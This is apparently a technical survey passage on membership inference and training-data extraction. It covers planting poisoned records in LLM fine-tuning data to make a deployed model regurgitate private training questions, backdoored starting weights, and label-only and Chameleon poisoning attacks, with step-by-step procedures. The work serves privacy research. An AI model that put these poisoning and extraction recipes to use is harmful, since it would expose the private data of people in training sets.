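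The attacker contributes ordinary questions and answers in the company's subject, such as mathematics. For each one, the attacker adds a second exchange in which the user asks for a question on a topic like matrices and the reply repeats the original question. From these pairs, the model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including ones the attacker did not write. After the model goes public, the attacker asks for questions on about 400 topics, many times each.

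The attacker sends more queries on topics whose replies are assigned low probability by a separate, untouched language model, because questions reproduced from private data are less predictable than questions any model could invent. This is the same reference-model correction used in membership inference.

For all four models and both datasets, planting 100 records among 5,040 genuine ones raised the share of training questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. On one mathematics dataset, 50 planted records raised the share from 2.4% to 8.8%, or from about 120 questions to about 440. The smallest gain was from 1.2% to 1.3%.

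These figures count the training questions that appear somewhere among roughly 40,000 replies. An attacker would still have to test the replies for membership to learn which were real training questions. Liu and colleagues include that step in their own extraction attack, which generates a large amount of text and then sorts it by membership score.

The planted records look like normal contributions. The best of four filters caught 39% of them, and about 63% of the records it flagged were not planted. A language model that judged the quality of each record caught 4%. The company can reduce the leak by training the model only on the answers, but in most cases poisoning still increased the remaining leak.

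Furukawa and Oprea compared their attack, in which a contributor plants records in the fine-tuning data, with other researchers' tampered starting model, which had been trained to reveal questions before the victim downloaded it. The contributor recovered more questions in every case, although planted records made up only about 2% of the fine-tuning data and about half of the tampered model's own training examples were used to train the backdoor. On several model and dataset combinations, the tampered model revealed fewer questions than an untampered one, so its backdoor may not have survived fine-tuning. One comparison cannot settle which route is stronger, but it shows that access to the data can help an attacker more than control of the starting weights.

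### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and the best-known membership results come from models with 125 million or fewer. In these experiments, larger models mostly leaked more. Wen and colleagues found this on average for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with one exception. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tampering with the starting model raised the TPR on the Enron emails from 2.4% to 6.3% for a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and from 6.4% to 29.3% for one with 774 million.

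Model size does not reliably predict how much poisoning increases leakage, though. Furukawa and Oprea found that the choice of dataset mattered as much. Poisoning tripled the share of questions recovered from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset and raised it by a fifth on the other. For their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran several attacks on fine-tuning and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with scale. Edits to the weights that had worked on older models lost much of their effect on newer ones. Those attacks were meant to make models misbehave, not leak data, so the findings apply here only by analogy.

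How developers fine-tune large models probably affects these attacks more than the number of parameters does. Full fine-tuning of a very large model is expensive, which makes LoRA and low-precision training attractive, and tampered weights were least effective in those settings. Planted text remained more effective. The Llama models that Al Mamun and colleagues attacked all used LoRA, and they leaked more than the smaller, fully fine-tuned ones. The amount of poisoned text also may not need to grow with the dataset. Furukawa and Oprea found that a fixed number of planted records worked about as well when the victim's fine-tuning set was larger, but they worked with thousands of records, and nobody has yet repeated the test with millions.

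## Altered queries

An attacker who gains access only after training cannot plant records or tamper with the starting weights, but can still choose what to send to the model. Altering the target record before querying can help in two situations. In the first, the model returns only a class label, so one ordinary query reveals almost nothing about membership. In the second, the model returns confidence scores, but IN and OUT models score the target too similarly for the attacker to tell them apart.

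### Distance to the decision boundary

With label-only access, the simplest attack calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. When half the candidates are members, the share of correct guesses is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If a model is right on every training record and on 90% of new ones, this attack is right 55% of the time. It cannot separate members from non-members that the model also classifies correctly, and a good model classifies nearly all non-members correctly.

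Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, recover the missing detail by measuring how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. The idea is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier computes its confidence as h(x) = σ(w·x + b), where w and b are its parameters and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The distance from x to the boundary is

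(w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(h(x)) / ‖w‖

The function σ⁻¹ is the logit, the same rescaling that LiRA applies to confidences. For a linear model, then, the distance to the boundary is LiRA's score divided by the constant ‖w‖, so an attacker who can measure the distance doesn't need confidence scores. If ‖w‖ is 2, a record with a confidence of 0.99 has a score of 4.6 and lies 2.3 from the boundary, and a record with a confidence of 0.999 lies 3.45 away.

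Training raises a model's confidence on its training examples, which amounts to pushing the decision boundary away from them. Neural networks are close to linear near any one input, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected an input's distance from the boundary to track the model's confidence, as it does in linear models.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that members were, as expected, farther from the decision boundary than non-members. For one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the smallest change they could find that altered the model's answer averaged 1.08 in length for members and 0.11 for non-members. They also calculated each record's certified radius, a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. The average radius was larger for members in 23 of the 24 models they trained, though sometimes only slightly (0.1036 against 0.1032 in one case).

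### Measuring the distance with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the distance, but can search for it. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, had already produced suitable algorithms. Both papers used one called HopSkipJump:

1. The attacker starts from some input that the model assigns to a different class from the target, such as a random image.
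2. The algorithm moves this input along the decision boundary, using the returned labels to stay on it, and reduces the distance to the target as it goes.
3. When the query budget runs out, the attacker takes the remaining distance as the estimate and calls the target a member if it exceeds a cut-off. A target that the model already misclassifies gets a distance of zero.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per target to match an attacker who could see inside the model. At the commercial price they quote, those queries cost about 25 cents per target. The table shows each attack's accuracy on their models when half the candidates were members.

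| Attack | CIFAR-100, 30,000 training pictures | MNIST, 1,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Member if classified correctly | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Boundary distance, labels only | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted copies, labels only | 89.2% | 58.7% |

Attacks that used only labels were therefore about as accurate as earlier attacks that used confidence scores. They also defeated defences that disguise a model's scores but leave its labels unchanged. One such defence, MemGuard, cut the accuracy of a confidence-based attack on Texas hospital records from 84% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing. A label-only attack on the same records had an accuracy of 80.3% with or without the defence.

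Limiting the number of queries would not help much either. Li and Zhang found that the AUC stopped improving after about 2,500 queries, but 131 queries were enough for an AUC of 0.82 on a CIFAR-10 model and 0.93 on a CIFAR-100 model, because even a crude estimate of the distance to the boundary separated members from non-members. They also showed that an attacker without shadow models can set the cut-off by making 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly not members, measuring their distances to the boundary, and picking a value within that range.

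A less demanding method skips the search and repeats the query with random changes. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, sent 100 perturbed copies of each target and counted the labels. If 93 copies come back as "ship", the attacker treats 0.93 as the model's confidence in "ship" and runs an ordinary confidence-based attack. The perturbations were random noise for pictures and, for records made of zeros and ones, flips of 0.5% to 1.5% of the entries. On zero-and-one records of places people had visited, the AUC was 0.89, the same as with real confidence scores. On CIFAR-100 pictures it was 0.66, compared with 0.78 with real scores. *Chameleon* combines a related kind of neighbour query with poisoning.

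### Why the early results look better than they are

The models in these experiments had memorised a great deal. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the small training sets of earlier studies because they wanted to show that attacks can succeed with labels alone wherever they succeed with confidence scores. By the formula above, the simplest attack's accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-100 implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones. The results are also averages over all candidates, so they do not show whether the attacker can identify any member with confidence.

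*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) used a boundary-distance attack with full access to the model's parameters as one of its baselines. It tested the attack on four kinds of network, each trained on about half of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Across the eight models, the attack's TPR at a 1% FPR was between 0.95% and 1.51%, which is hardly better than guessing, and its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.68.

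Easy images probably defeat this attack, as they do the simple loss attack, because they lie far from the decision boundary of any competent model. The search for the boundary also adds errors. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual form of HopSkipJump depends heavily on its random starting image and missed the nearest part of the boundary for more than half of the records. The paper's attack instead tries every other class in the early steps, continues towards the nearest one, and compares the target's distance with those of neighbouring points. This improved the TPR at low FPRs on both CIFAR datasets.

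In *OSLO* (2024), the attacker uses their own models to make an adversarial version of the target example, rather than searching for one through repeated queries, and sends it to the victim's model once. Labels for members are harder to change this way, so if the model still gives the right label, the target is probably a member. At a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-100, *OSLO* found at least seven times as many members as earlier label-only attacks.

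### Optimising the query against shadow models

An attacker who sees the model's confidence scores can already run LiRA. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen and colleagues tested whether a better input would widen the gap between IN and OUT scores. They reasoned that training on an ordinary target barely changes the model's confidence on that target, but may change the model's behaviour more at a nearby point. The membership inference game allows the attacker to query that point.

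Let x′ be the altered picture and y the target's correct label. With n IN models and m OUT models, the attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(x′, y; IN model i) + (1/m) Σ L_out(x′, y; OUT model j)

Here L is the usual loss and L_out is −log(1 − p), where p is a model's confidence in y. The first term is small when IN models are confident that x′ belongs to class y, and the second is small when OUT models are not. (The paper's prose describes the opposite arrangement, which would separate the two groups equally well.)

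The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker trains 64 shadow models, as for LiRA, so that about half have seen the target.
2. The attacker starts from the target picture, sometimes with a little noise added.
3. The attacker draws two IN and two OUT models at random and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective on those four models.
4. The attacker adjusts the pixels accordingly, then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.
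5. After 40 rounds of steps 3 and 4, the attacker has one optimised query, and repeats the procedure to make ten.
6. The attacker sends all ten to the victim's model, applies LiRA's test to each answer, with the shadow models' scores on the same altered picture for comparison, and averages the results.

Ten queries work better than one because random draws lead each search to a different altered picture, which tests the model in a slightly different way. In the experiments, adding queries consistently improved both the AUC and the TPR.

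In the offline version, the attacker has no IN models and drops the first term of the objective. The search then finds a picture on which models not trained on the target all behave in a known way. If the victim's model behaves differently, the attacker takes that as evidence of membership.

### Overfitting to the shadow models

The pull-back in step 4 was essential. Without it, the search easily found pictures that perfectly separated the IN and OUT shadow models, but these pictures produced effectively random confidences on models left out of the search. The attack therefore failed on the victim's model.

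This is overfitting, because the attacker fits the picture's pixels to the shadow models just as training fits a model's parameters to data. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 adjustable values, but the attacker had only 64 shadow models to fit, so the search can exploit chance features of those models that the victim's model does not share.

Drawing a few models at each step helps a little, as it does in normal training, and it saves memory. Using two models of each kind instead of 32 raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by about two percentage points. The bound on each pixel did most of the work:

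‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

No pixel value may differ from the original x by more than ε. Wen and colleagues set ε to 2 for the CIFAR pictures, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the change is invisible to a person. They attribute the bound's effect to nearby pictures remaining in the same region of the loss function as the target. A complementary explanation is that the target's influence on the model is strongest near the target, and further away the differences between IN and OUT shadow models are increasingly due to chance.

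Their measurements are consistent with both explanations. As they loosened the bound, the objective on the shadow models kept improving, while success against an unseen model rose to a peak and then fell. On CIFAR-10, the attack did slightly worse at ε = 1 than at ε = 2, and much worse at larger values.

The choice of objective also affects how well a query transfers to the victim's model. Wen and colleagues tried six objectives, all of which separated the shadow models perfectly. The best one used the model's raw score for the correct class instead of probabilities, raising it in one group of shadow models and lowering it in the other. With IN models, all six beat LiRA, with TPRs between 19.9% and 22.0% at a 1% FPR. In the offline version, only two beat LiRA, and the other four did worse than querying with the unaltered target.

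### What optimised queries add

Wen and colleagues attacked 5,000 random images in each of five runs, using wide residual networks that reached 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figures are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Dataset | LiRA | Optimised queries | LiRA, offline | Optimised queries, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.84% | 21.98% | 9.85% | 12.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.92% | 56.83% | 42.02% | 44.78% |
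| MNIST | 3.95% | 5.23% | 2.66% | 3.06% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack finds nearly a quarter more members than LiRA at the same FPR. Random noise of the same size gave a TPR of 17.87%, almost the same as LiRA's, so the gain comes from the direction of the perturbation. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive answer from the attack is correct 18% of the time, compared with 15% for LiRA.

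The attack improved less on other networks. With IN models available, the TPR rose from 17.05% to 19.34% on ResNet-18 but only from 20.48% to 20.87% on VGG and from 16.58% to 17.05% on ConvMixer. Each run has about 2,500 members, so the sampling error after five runs is roughly 0.4 percentage points, and the last two gains could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the attack works best on architectures whose decision boundaries are similar each time they are trained, because a query optimised on shadow models then also fits the victim's model. The order of the online gains roughly agrees with this.

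The relative gains are larger offline, a setting Wen and colleagues consider more realistic because the attacker does not need to train new models for every target. The AUC on VGG rose from 0.50 to 0.66, and the TPR from 9.8% to 15.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, an attacker who can train IN models does better with plain LiRA (17.84%) than with optimised queries offline (12.60%). Optimised queries added little against models trained with differential privacy.

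The optimised version adds little computation compared with training the shadow models, which both attacks need. On one graphics card, ten queries took 0.63 seconds per target for LiRA and 2.44 seconds for the optimised version. For 5,000 targets, that is about 50 minutes compared with 3 hours 25 minutes, not counting the time to train 65 networks.

### An objective built on LiRA's own score

In *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*, Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) optimise the quantity that LiRA will later test. Writing φ for the logit-scaled confidence in the correct class, their attacker looks for the change Δ that minimises the average over pairs of shadow models of

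φ(x + Δ; OUT model) − φ(x + Δ; IN model), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Minimising this difference makes IN scores as high as possible relative to OUT scores, which widens the gap between the two means but does not account for the spread of the scores. One of the six objectives that Wen and colleagues had tested was based on the same scaled score. It came third online, at 20.0%, and last offline, at 8.0%.

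Ali and colleagues wanted an attack that works on simple datasets, where models overfit little. At a 1% FPR, their attack reached a TPR of 6% on both Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST, while offline LiRA reached 0% and 2%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, offline LiRA was slightly better. The best ε was again small (0.02), and success fell when they increased it.

These gains are hard to interpret. The test used 200 targets, about half of them members, so an FPR of 1% means about one false positive, and a TPR of 6% means about six members found instead of two or none. The comparison is also uneven, because the new attack had IN models and offline LiRA did not. Ali and colleagues left out online LiRA because they said it would need 10,000 shadow models, but Carlini and colleagues avoid this by sharing one pool of models among all targets, much as Ali and colleagues do. Without that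 baseline, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the altered picture.

### Building a query inside the model

Kravchik Taub and colleagues give their attacker the model itself, including its parameters. *LeakBoost* starts from an image of random noise, x_g, and adjusts it until the network responds to it internally as it responds to the target x. The attacker minimises

Σ λ_l · d(e_l(x_g), e_l(x)) over a chosen set of layers l

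where e_l(x) is the list of activations (intermediate values) that layer l produces for x, d is the mean squared difference, and λ_l weights the layers. The attacker then passes the finished image to an existing membership test called GLiR. This test looks at how training on an input would change the model's parameters, and asks whether that change is more typical of a member.

The attack uses no shadow models and has no pixel bound. It does not need the bound because the attacker optimises the image on the target model itself, so the image does not have to transfer to another model. However, the attacker does need to limit the number of optimisation steps. On ViT-4, a small transformer network, the signal was strongest after 80 steps and had almost vanished after 200.

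| TPR at 1% FPR | CIFAR-10, GLiR alone | CIFAR-10, LeakBoost | CIFAR-100, GLiR alone | CIFAR-100, LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | 0.9% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet | 1.3% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| DenseNet | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The improvement is very large on two networks and close to zero on the other two. Kravchik Taub and colleagues conclude that deeper convolutional networks leak less when probed in this way. This may be true of their probe, but ResNet-18 can still leak under other attacks. Their ResNet-18 classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly and 89.5% of new ones, and LiRA found 17% of members at a 1% FPR on the ResNet-18 models of Wen and colleagues, without access to the parameters. *LeakBoost* did not compare against LiRA, and all its baselines were close to guessing at that FPR, so a tenfold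 gain over them does not show that the attack beats the best passive one.

Kravchik Taub and colleagues also gave the attacker an unusual advantage. They chose the layers, number of steps and other settings for each model by testing them on 2,000 known members of its training set. An auditor working for the model's owner could do this, but an outsider usually could not. On AlexNet, the results varied unpredictably with the settings. The images also helped only one kind of membership test. In three others, the changes were small and often negative.

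### Queries made of words

Wen, Ali, Kravchik Taub and their colleagues all tested on images. The method suits images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and compute the effect, whereas words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Wen and colleagues say the search could be difficult for text and tables. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) makes the same point about measuring the distance to a decision boundary, and adds that language models are usually much larger than image models, so each search step takes more computation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected existing adversarial techniques for language to carry over, but did not try them. The poisoning attack of Al Mamun and colleagues searches for tokens to put in front of planted records, which suggests that searching over words is at least feasible when the attacker has a substitute model.

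*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) optimises which words of a text query to hide, without rewriting the text. It attacks diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden words instead of adding one word at a time. The attacker hides some words of the target and measures how well the fine-tuned model restores them. An earlier attack averaged over many hiding patterns. *JUMP* instead hides together the words that the public model from before fine-tuning predicts with the least confidence, and compares how well the two models restore them. Across six kinds of text, this raised the mean AUC from 0.82 to 0.90 on the model LLaDA and from 0.85 to 0.94 on the model Dream.

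The gain shows that the choice of query matters for text as well. But the attacker chooses only which of the target's own words to hide, from a limited number of positions, and the method depends on a model that fills in blanks. The result does not show that an attacker could reword a record to separate IN from OUT models, the way Wen and colleagues alter pixels to do so.

### Queries compared with poisons

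The published figures for queries and poisons use different FPRs, so the table converts the TPRs of four attacks on CIFAR-10 into gaps between IN and OUT scores, measured in standard deviations. The conversion again assumes Gaussian scores with equal variance.

| What the attacker changes | FPR | TPR before | TPR after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query (ten optimised pictures) | 1% | 17.84% | 21.98% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
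| Half of the training data | 0.1% | 9% | 16% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| The starting weights of a CLIP model | 1% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Eight mislabelled copies of the target | 0.1% | 7% | 59% | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Optimised queries widen the gap by about 0.15, while mislabelled copies widen it by about 1.7, more than ten times as much. At an FPR of 1%, this corresponds to a rise in the TPR from 18% to 22% for optimised queries and from about 24% to about 84% for mislabelled copies.

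The ratio is approximate because the set-ups differ. Wen and colleagues sent ten queries per target, where Tramèr and colleagues sent one, and trained about half as many shadow models. The networks also differed, and the CLIP models were fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. A single gap also poorly summarises a mixture of exposed and nearly safe records. But both groups chose their targets at random, trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 and started from similar test accuracies, and none of the differences could plausibly account for a factor of ten.

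The difference is this size because mislabelled copies increase the target's influence on the model, whereas a query can only detect influence that is already there. If the target barely influenced the model, any query will reveal little, and in the nearest-neighbour classifier there was sometimes nothing to detect. LiRA already queries the target itself, where its influence is likely to be large, so a better query can at most recover some remaining information nearby.

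Altering queries has practical advantages over poisoning that the table leaves out. The attacker can choose the target after the model exists, needs no access to the training data, and leaves nothing there for the owner to find. A client who wants to check that a company has deleted a picture may be unable to plant records and may not want to damage the model. For such a client, optimising the queries adds little computation, since the shadow models require far more.

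An attacker who can poison the data could also optimise the queries, using shadow models trained with the same poisons. Tramèr and colleagues queried the victim's model only with the unaltered target, so optimised queries might improve on their results. The gain would probably be small for targets that the poisons have already exposed almost completely, and larger when the attacker can insert only one or two poisons.

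## Adaptive poisoning when a model returns only labels

Many organisations release a model's decision but not its confidence, as when a bank tells an applicant only whether it has approved a loan. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a target to the training data exposes the target almost completely to an attacker who sees confidence scores, but it can leave an attacker who sees only labels worse off than with no poisoning. *Chameleon*, an attack that Harsh Chaudhari, Giorgio Severi, Alina Oprea and Jonathan Ullman presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, avoids this problem by choosing the number of copies separately for each target.

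### Too few copies and too many

A label reveals membership only if IN and OUT models label the target differently. Without poisoning they seldom do, because a good model classifies most images correctly whether or not it trained on them. Mislabelled copies of the target lower confidence in the correct label faster in OUT models than in IN models, so after enough copies the OUT models give the wrong label while the IN models still give the correct one. Adding a few more copies causes over-poisoning, where the IN models also switch to the wrong label and the difference disappears.

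Over-poisoning does little harm when the attacker sees confidence scores, because models trained with and without the target still give different scores after their labels have become the same. On CIFAR-10, Chaudhari and colleagues found that eight poisoned copies per target raised LiRA's TPR at a 1% FPR from 16.2% to 91.4%. The same kind of poisoning cut the TPR of the label-only boundary-distance attack from 1.1% to 0%.

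Planting fewer copies of every target does not solve the problem, because any fixed number will be too small for some targets and too large for others. For example, a single copy affected the models' confidence quite differently on two CIFAR-10 pictures, a car and a ship.

### Choosing the number of copies

The attacker works out the right number on shadow models before planting anything in the victim's data:

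1. The attacker trains several OUT models on data from the same population as the victim's, without the target.
2. The attacker averages these models' confidence in the target's right label.
3. If the average is above a threshold, the attacker adds one mislabelled copy of the target to the shadow models' training data, trains new models and measures again.
4. Once the average reaches the threshold or falls below it, the attacker stops and plants that number of copies in the victim's data.

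The victim's model returns only labels, but the attacker can read confidence scores from their own models. Chaudhari and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.15 and used eight OUT models. This stage needs no IN models because they stay more confident in the right label, so the OUT models always fall below the threshold first.

Suppose the target is a ship, the copies are labeled "frog", and a model answers "ship" whenever its confidence in "ship" exceeds 0.5. The confidences below are invented and cover four models of each kind. The attacker would see only the OUT columns.

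| Copies | Confidence in "ship", OUT models | OUT average | OUT models that answer "ship" | Confidence in "ship", IN models | IN models that answer "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.97 | 4 of 4 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00, 0.99 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.45, 0.32 | 0.38 | 1 of 4 | 0.96, 0.85, 0.92, 0.91 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.12, 0.03, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 of 4 | 0.74, 0.41, 0.66, 0.59 | 3 of 4 |

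The average drops below 0.15 at two copies, so the attacker plants two. If the attacker calls the target a member whenever the answer is "ship", one copy and two copies give the same accuracy, 87.5%. But a quarter of the OUT models would produce a false positive with one copy, and none would with two. The low threshold therefore suits an attacker who wants few false positives and will accept missing some members. With eight copies, the IN models would probably answer "frog" too, so the attacker would learn nothing.

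Chaudhari and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25 worked well, and that thresholds close to zero led to over-poisoning. Using more OUT models makes the estimate steadier. On CIFAR-10, the TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 13.1% with one OUT model to 22.9% with eight and 24.1% with 64.

The attacker must add the poisons before training and cannot change them afterwards. If the victim's data or training method differs from the attacker's simulation, the number of copies may be wrong. In the experiments, the shadow models and the victims' models appear to have trained on random halves of the same pool, which would make the simulation more accurate than a real attacker could count on.

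### Building a score from labels

A single label shows only whether the model classified the target correctly, so the attacker cannot adjust the balance between true and false positives. *Chameleon* therefore also queries slightly altered versions of the target and counts how many the model misclassifies. For images, these are random augmentations such as flips or crops.

An altered picture helps only if the poisons affect it as they affect the target. To check this, the attacker uses IN and OUT models, fits a Gaussian to the logit-scaled confidences on the target and another to those on each candidate, and compares the two curves by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. If the target's scores have mean m and standard deviation s, and the candidate's have mean m_c and standard deviation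 s_c, the divergence is

KL = log(s / s_c) + (s_c² + (m_c − m)²) / (2s²) − ½

The attacker keeps a candidate if the divergence is at most 0.75 for both the IN models and the OUT models. At this threshold, if the two curves being compared are equally wide, their means can differ by up to about 1.2 standard deviations.

These comparisons use models trained without poisons. Chaudhari and colleagues found that adding two poisons shifted a close neighbour's confidences much as it shifted the target's, but barely changed those of a remote neighbour. A stricter limit of 0.25 gave a TPR of 23.5% at a 1% FPR, and a loose limit of 1.75 gave 17.3%.

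After the victim has trained its model, the attacker queries it with the target and its neighbours and computes

f = number of wrong labels / number of queries

A low f, the fraction of wrong answers, suggests that the target is a member. If 6 of 64 answers are wrong, f is 0.09 and the target is probably a member, whereas if 60 are wrong, f is 0.94 and it probably is not. Going from 16 to 64 queries raised the TPR by only 0.6 percentage points, although the AUC rose by three.

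### One set of shadow models for many targets

Repeating the first stage for every target would require training 40 models per target (eight OUT models in each of five rounds, with zero to four copies), or 20,000 models for 500 targets. Treating targets separately would also ignore any effect that one target's poisons have on another.

*Chameleon* handles all the targets together. The attacker draws 16 random halves of a dataset that includes every target, so each target is missing from about eight of them. In each round the attacker trains one model on each half, plus all the poisons chosen so far. For every target, the attacker averages the confidence of the models whose half lacked it, and adds one more copy only for targets that are still above the threshold. With m OUT models per target and at most k_max copies, the total is

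2 × (k_max + 1) × m

which is 80 models for m = 8 and k_max = 4, whatever the number of targets. The first round, which has no poisons, also supplies the IN and OUT models for choosing neighbours.

Training the 80 models took about 107 minutes on one graphics card. A version with 16 models took 21 minutes and still had a TPR of 15.8% at a 1% FPR. The boundary-distance attack took 29 minutes on the same 500 targets, and its TPR was 1.1%.

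### Results

Chaudhari and colleagues chose 500 targets at random from each dataset and attacked 64 models, half of them trained with any given target. That gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. The image classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, trained with standard precautions against overfitting. The datasets were the two CIFAR sets, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and the Purchase-100 shopping records.

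| Dataset | Average copies per target | TPR at 0.1% FPR, boundary distance | TPR at 0.1% FPR, *Chameleon* | TPR at 1% FPR, boundary distance | TPR at 1% FPR, *Chameleon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3.5 | 0.04% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.08% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 0.02% | 29.6% | 3.6% | 52.5% |
| Purchase-100, two-layer network | not reported | not reported | 18.3% | not reported | 45.8% |

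If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive prediction on CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% FPR is correct 46% of the time with *Chameleon* and less than 1% of the time with the boundary-distance attack. *Chameleon* also needs only 64 queries per target, compared with about 2,500 for the other attack. Chaudhari and colleagues gave the older attack an advantage in this comparison by letting it use the model's parameters to measure the distance directly.

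On CIFAR-10, this label-only attacker does somewhat better than LiRA with confidence scores and no poisons (22.8% against 16.2%), so returning only labels does not make up for letting an attacker plant data. Hiding the scores still gives substantial protection against a poisoner, since the same researchers measured 91.4% for one who could see them.

Attacking all 500 CIFAR-10 targets took about 700 poisons, or 2.8% of the clean data, and test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. One or two mislabelled pictures per target are also harder to find than eight identical ones.

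The attack worked similarly on larger ResNets. It worked better on VGG-16, a much bigger network pretrained on ImageNet, with a TPR of 29.4% at a 1% FPR. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the network's size. The result is also an early sign that pretraining, which greatly reduces what a passive attacker learns, may not protect against poisoning, but they did not measure how much the VGG-16 model leaked without poisons.

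### How much the adaptive choice adds

*Chameleon* differs from the boundary-distance attack in its shadow models and neighbour queries as well as its poisons, so the table above does not isolate the effect of poisoning. On CIFAR-100, poisons explain only part of the difference in results, because *Chameleon* added an average of 0.6 copies per target, which means at least 40% of the targets received none. OUT models had little confidence in the right label for these images, so a right answer was good evidence of membership even without poisoning. An attacker with shadow models can find such targets in advance.

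To compare adaptive with fixed poisoning, Chaudhari and colleagues ran six versions of their attack on CIFAR-10, each using the same number of copies for every target. The best of these had a TPR of 8.1% at a 1% FPR, compared with 22.9% for the adaptive attack. The AUC was 0.76 both for the adaptive attack and for the version with one copy per target.

The invented example suggests why the two measures give different results. One copy is about right on average, so the AUC is good. But for some targets one copy is too few, and OUT models still label them and their neighbours correctly. Those non-members are indistinguishable from members, so the attacker ranks them at the top, and they use up the few false positives allowed.

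### A theory of the best number of poisons

In an appendix, Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how well the best possible attack could do if the attacker saw only the model's label for the target. They make three assumptions:

- Training picks a model at random, and the probability of a model is proportional to e^(−errors/τ), where "errors" counts the training records it mislabels. The temperature τ sets how strongly training avoids errors.
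- Before training, all models are equally likely.
- The model's label for the target depends only on the k poisons and on whether the original is present, and on nothing else in the training data.

The third assumption follows from the finding of Tramèr and colleagues that different models poisoned against the same target gave it very similar scores.

Suppose there are C classes, the right label is "ship" and the poisons are labelled "frog". In an OUT model, answering "frog" contradicts no record, and every other answer contradicts all k poisons. In an IN model, "frog" contradicts the original, "ship" contradicts the k poisons, and any third label contradicts all k + 1 records. Adding up the weights gives

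P(right label, OUT) = 1 / (e^(k/τ) + C − 1)

P(right label, IN) = 1 / (e^((k−1)/τ) + 1 + (C − 2)·e^(−1/τ))

The best attacker calls the target a member when the label is right. If this produces too many false positives, the attacker does so only some of the time. If it produces fewer than the limit allows, the attacker also calls a random share of the wrongly labelled targets members. With the paper's settings for CIFAR-10, τ = 0.5 and C = 10, the formulas give these values:

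| Copies k | Right label, OUT | Right label, IN | Highest TPR at 5% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 32% | 26.6% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1.2% |

In theory, as the attacker plants more copies, the TPR rises and then falls towards the FPR, where the attack is no better than guessing. Chaudhari and colleagues plotted the predicted curve for a 5% FPR beside results from a fixed-poisoning version of their attack, and the measured TPR also rose and then fell. The theory also implies that an attacker who tolerates fewer false positives should plant more copies. The best number is one at a 5% FPR, two at 1% and three at 0.1%, because each extra copy makes an OUT model less likely to answer correctly.

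The theory explains over-poisoning well, but its numbers are unreliable. Without poisons, it predicts that OUT models label the target at random, because the third assumption excludes everything else a model learns about ships. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail in this case. The supposed optimum is also too low. In the formulas, a correct label is at most e^(1/τ) times as likely from an IN model as from an OUT model, which is 7.4 times for τ = 0.5. The TPR at a 1% FPR could therefore never exceed 7.4%, yet *Chameleon* reached 22.8% on CIFAR-10. A smaller τ would raise the limit, but the researchers set τ by hand instead of estimating it from data. The formulas also treat all targets alike, so they cannot explain why some targets need more copies than others, the observation the attack relies on.

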